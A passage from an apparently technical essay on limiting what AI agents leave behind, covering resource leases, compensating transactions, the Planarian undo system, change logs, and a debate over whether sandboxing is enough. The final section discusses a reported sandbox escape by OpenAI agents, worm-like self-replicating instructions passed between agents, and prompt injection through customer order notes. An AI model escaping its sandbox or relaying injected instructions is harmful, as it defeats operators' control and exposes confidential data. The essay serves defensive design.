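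The main drawback is the work of defining narrow permissions for each kind of task. If they are too narrow, the agent will fail halfway through, and a hurried administrator may respond by granting too much. Simple substitution doesn't work for services that require the client to compute a signature from the secret, so the proxy has to sign those requests as well.

### Leases on what the agent creates

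In their 1989 paper *Leases*, Cary Gray and David Cheriton proposed leases for computers that keep local copies of files from a shared server. The server grants a computer a lease on a file for a fixed term, during which nobody can change the file without the computer's approval, so the local copy stays accurate. If the computer crashes and can't respond, the server only has to wait for the lease to expire before allowing a change. A computer that still needs the file can renew its lease.

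If a computer's lease on a file had no time limit, a crash could block changes to the file until somebody repaired the computer. Shorter leases reduce that delay but require more renewals. Gray and Cheriton found that leases of around ten seconds worked well for the file system they studied.

The same idea suits a storage bucket that an agent creates. Suppose the bucket has a one-hour lease, which the harness renews every 20 minutes while the task is running. If the harness crashes or forgets the bucket, the renewals stop and the bucket disappears anyway. With a term of L and a renewal every R, a leftover resource lasts between

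L − R and L

after the harness stops renewing, or 40 to 60 minutes here. One failed renewal does no harm. If a company runs 1,000 tasks a day and each creates two such resources, the average number of leftovers at any time is

2,000 × 50 minutes ÷ 1,440 minutes ≈ 69.

With neither leases nor any other clean-up, the company would accumulate another 2,000 every day.

The agent must not be able to renew its own leases, either directly or through something else, such as a scheduled job it creates in the cloud account. While the task runs, only the harness should renew them. After the task ends, keeping a resource should require a named person's approval, as with any other exception to teardown.

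Leases work best when the service that holds the resource enforces them. Cloud storage can often delete files after a set time, and many services issue links and tokens that expire. For resources without built-in expiry, the operator has to run a program that finds lapsed leases and deletes whatever they covered. If that program breaks, those resources remain after their leases lapse, so the operator needs a way to notice that the program has failed.

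A lease removes the original but not copies made while it existed. It can also delete something that has become useful. For example, a colleague might connect a sales dashboard to the bucket on Monday and find it broken on Tuesday. An operator can reduce the harm by warning the owner, cutting off access when the lease ends, and deleting the data a week later. This keeps the data longer but gives people a chance to complain before the loss is permanent.

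### Reversing changes that can't simply lapse

A lease works for things the agent adds. But if the agent overwrites a price in a database, letting the new price expire isn't enough, because somebody has to put the old one back.

Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem dealt with a related problem in *Sagas* (1987). A database transaction normally takes effect completely or not at all, and it may lock the data it uses until it finishes. A transaction that runs for hours can therefore hold up everyone else. Garcia-Molina and Salem divided a long job into short transactions T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ, and gave each one that might need reversing a compensating transaction, C₁, C₂ and so on. The system then guarantees one of two outcomes. Either the whole job finishes,

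T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ,

or it stops after some step j and the system reverses the completed steps in the opposite order,

T₁, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₁.

Compensation undoes what a step was meant to do, but it doesn't necessarily restore the exact earlier state. If a step books one seat on a flight, its compensation should subtract one from the number of bookings rather than restore the old number, because other customers may have booked seats in the meantime. Others may have seen the flight as full because of a booking that the system later cancelled, and compensation can't change what they did as a result.

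In the sales task, deleting the bucket would compensate for creating it, and restoring the previous version of a file would compensate for overwriting it. Sending the email has no real compensation, because a correction only adds another email. Irreversible steps should therefore come last, after everything that might fail has succeeded.

Long tasks make complete reversal less likely. If an agent makes 20 outside changes and each has a 95% chance of being reversible, independently of the others, the chance that all of them are is

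0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%.

### Planarian's approach to undo

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PLANARIAN*, combine compensation with snapshots of the sandbox. Their system, Planarian, lets a user, a harness or the agent itself return to an earlier point in a task. For local state, it saves the files and running processes, copying only what has changed since the last snapshot. For outside services, which may have no snapshot feature, it places a proxy between the harness and the service. When the agent changes a database, the proxy does the following:

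1. It checks whether it knows how to reverse the request, and refuses the request if it doesn't.
2. It saves the rows that the request will change or delete.
3. It carries out the request.
4. It notes which rows the request affected.
5. It adds a reversing action to an undo log.

The database treats the second, third and fourth steps as one transaction, so a crash can't leave a change without the information needed to reverse it. To roll back, Planarian stops the sandbox, applies the reversing actions from last to first, and restores the files and processes. The agent keeps its memory of the failed attempt, and the harness adds a note to the context about what Planarian has restored and how earlier attempts ended, so the model can try something else.

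Undo added little time. In 50 database tasks, saving a snapshot after every request and rolling back both the sandbox and the database added 3% to total time. Database requests took 1.3 times as long, but this slowdown accounted for less than 0.3% of total time because agents spend most of their time waiting for the model. In two sets of tasks that changed only the sandbox, Planarian added 1% and less than 3%, while a method that saved a full snapshot each time added 20% and 59%.

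Guo and colleagues also report that rollback let an agent score 15 times as high in a Mario game and 1.4 times as high in two other games. Part of the gain may have come from the snapshots affecting the games' timing, since an agent that had its state saved but couldn't roll back also beat the ordinary agent. None of the games tests whether rollback can reverse changes in an outside service.

Planarian's prototype can reverse only database commands. The timing tests replayed recorded requests, so they don't measure how many of an ordinary agent's actions the proxy would refuse. Refusals could seriously limit the agent's usefulness, because an agent allowed only reversible actions can't send the sales manager's email.

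Planarian's consistency guarantee also assumes that nobody else changes the data the agent is using. Suppose the agent lowers a price from 100 to 90 and a colleague then raises it to 95. If Planarian restores the saved row, the price goes back to 100 and the colleague's change is lost. Restoring the old number of bookings would cause the same error, which could happen often in a shared company database.

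Planarian does not quite provide teardown for outside changes either. It reverses everything after the chosen point, but after a successful task an operator would want to keep the report and remove only the changes nobody declared. It can also reverse only requests that pass through its proxy. If a script in the sandbox contacts a service directly, the undo log has no entry for it, so compensation depends on egress limits that block direct connections. The undo log also contains old data, including rows that somebody may have had good reason to delete, so it needs an expiry date.

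Other systems avoid some of these difficulties by keeping changes provisional. Guo and colleagues group SagaLLM (2025), LogAct (2026) and Cordon (2026) as systems that either correct the effects of an agent's actions or delay making them final. Delay is the better choice for email. The harness can hold a message in an outbox until the task has succeeded and somebody has checked the message, but the agent then can't receive a reply during the task.

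The databases Dolt and Neon offer branches, which are separate versions of the data. An agent could work on its own branch while everyone else uses the original. The operator can discard the branch if the task goes wrong, much as it would discard a microVM. If the task goes well, somebody has to merge the agent's changes with any that other people have made in the meantime. This approach only works with services that support branches.

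Being able to undo an action can also save people's time, because they may not need to approve it first. Docker recommends requiring explicit authorisation for external and destructive actions, but not for every routine or reversible one. Claude Cowork has a folder setting that lets the agent read and write files but not delete them. The agent could still ruin a file by overwriting it, so the setting works best with storage that keeps old versions.

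### A record of every outside change

Leases and compensation both depend on a record of changes, although the record itself doesn't stop or reverse anything. For each change, the record should identify the task, the system, what was created or altered, the owner, and how to reverse or end it. The proxy or the outside service should write the record, because the agent may omit something by mistake or on purpose.

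Each task also needs its own identity. Many of OpenAI's agents shared one credential for the package server, so no one could tell from the account name alone which agent had written a file. With a separate credential for each task, an investigator could have listed everything that one task had changed.

Reconstructing such a record afterwards is slow. According to thezvi, OpenAI was still reviewing past activity by its agents in late September and had notified dozens of outside organisations whose sites or services the agents might have affected. thezvi also cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were together examining tens of thousands of security incidents. The circumstances were exceptional, but an ordinary company that discovers a faulty agent after six months would face the same kind of search.

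Records cost very little useful work. They take storage and may contain private information, and nobody benefits from them unless somebody reads them.

### Applying the remedies to the sales report

If the sales agent keeps its network access and does the job as it originally did, the operator can deal with most of what it leaves behind, but not all of it.

| What the agent leaves | Best remedy | What remains |
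|---|---|---|
| The storage bucket | A lease that ends soon after the task | A small charge, and any copies made while the bucket existed |
| The cloud credential | A proxy holds it and the operator revokes it at teardown | Everything the agent did with it |
| The report | Declare it and give it an expiry date | Copies that colleagues have downloaded |
| The email | Hold it for approval before sending | The message, permanently, once it has gone |
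| Order data sent to an outside address | Block the address beforehand | The copy, permanently, if the block fails |

If the email links to the report instead of attaching it, the operator can make the link expire. The message then stays in the colleague's inbox but no longer gives access to the figures. This doesn't help if the colleague has already saved the file, or if the agent wrote the week's total in the message.

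The copied data are the worst case, because leases, revoked credentials and undo logs act only on systems the operator still controls. An outside party with a copy of the orders can keep it indefinitely. Only preventing the transfer helps, so an operator with confidential data should focus mainly on restricting egress and permissions. For resources in the operator's own cloud account, leases are usually enough and interfere much less with the agent's work than those restrictions.

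### Whether sandboxing is enough

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) observe in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that the AI safety community has largely treated this year's incidents as an alignment crisis, meaning a failure to give models the right goals. Many security specialists instead blame badly built sandboxes.

Green's warning that connected personal agents could spread a worm is a strong reason not to rely on sandboxing alone. The worm could spread even if every sandbox worked as designed, because its instructions would travel in messages that the agents were allowed to send and read. Green adds that OpenAI's alignment researchers have found that models will pass on self-replicating malicious instructions, although nobody has yet seen such an attack in the wild. Expiry dates wouldn't help much, since a worm can spread through a company before any practical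 lease on its email runs out.

The best reply is that the July incident involved poor sandboxes and so can't show that good ones are insufficient. In a comment that Willison quotes, the security researcher Thomas Ptacek says an openly available model from 2025, with suitable software around it, could have escaped in the same way. He thinks people were surprised only because they assumed OpenAI's sandboxes were sounder. Coder's chief executive likewise argues in TechRadar that a properly configured sandbox would have led to a very different outcome. Coder has a commercial interest in this view, but some of Green's own account supports it. Green criticises OpenAI for rebuilding the package server in early July without patching a Linux kernel flaw that had been public for weeks.

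In Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), the computer scientist James Mickens calls for stronger sandboxes and mentions his group's work on new software and hardware to make escapes harder. When the group published that work last year, some people told its members they were guarding against science fiction.

This reply is convincing about the July escape, but it doesn't answer the worm argument. A better sandbox can stop an agent from breaking out, but an agent whose job is to answer email has to read messages from strangers and send replies. Thoughtworks' *So, you want to run OpenClaw?* argues that no sandbox removes this trade-off, and cites Willison's description of the dangerous combination of untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to communicate with the outside.

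The sales agent can easily have all three, because customers may type notes into their orders, the figures are confidential, and the agent sends email. But it doesn't need them all. If the harness sends a fixed announcement and the agent has no other way to send data out, a malicious note in an order can still spoil the report but can't cause the figures to be sent to a stranger. A personal assistant that answers its owner's mail couldn't do its job under the same restriction. Its owner could approve every outgoing message, but would then be doing much of the assistant's work.
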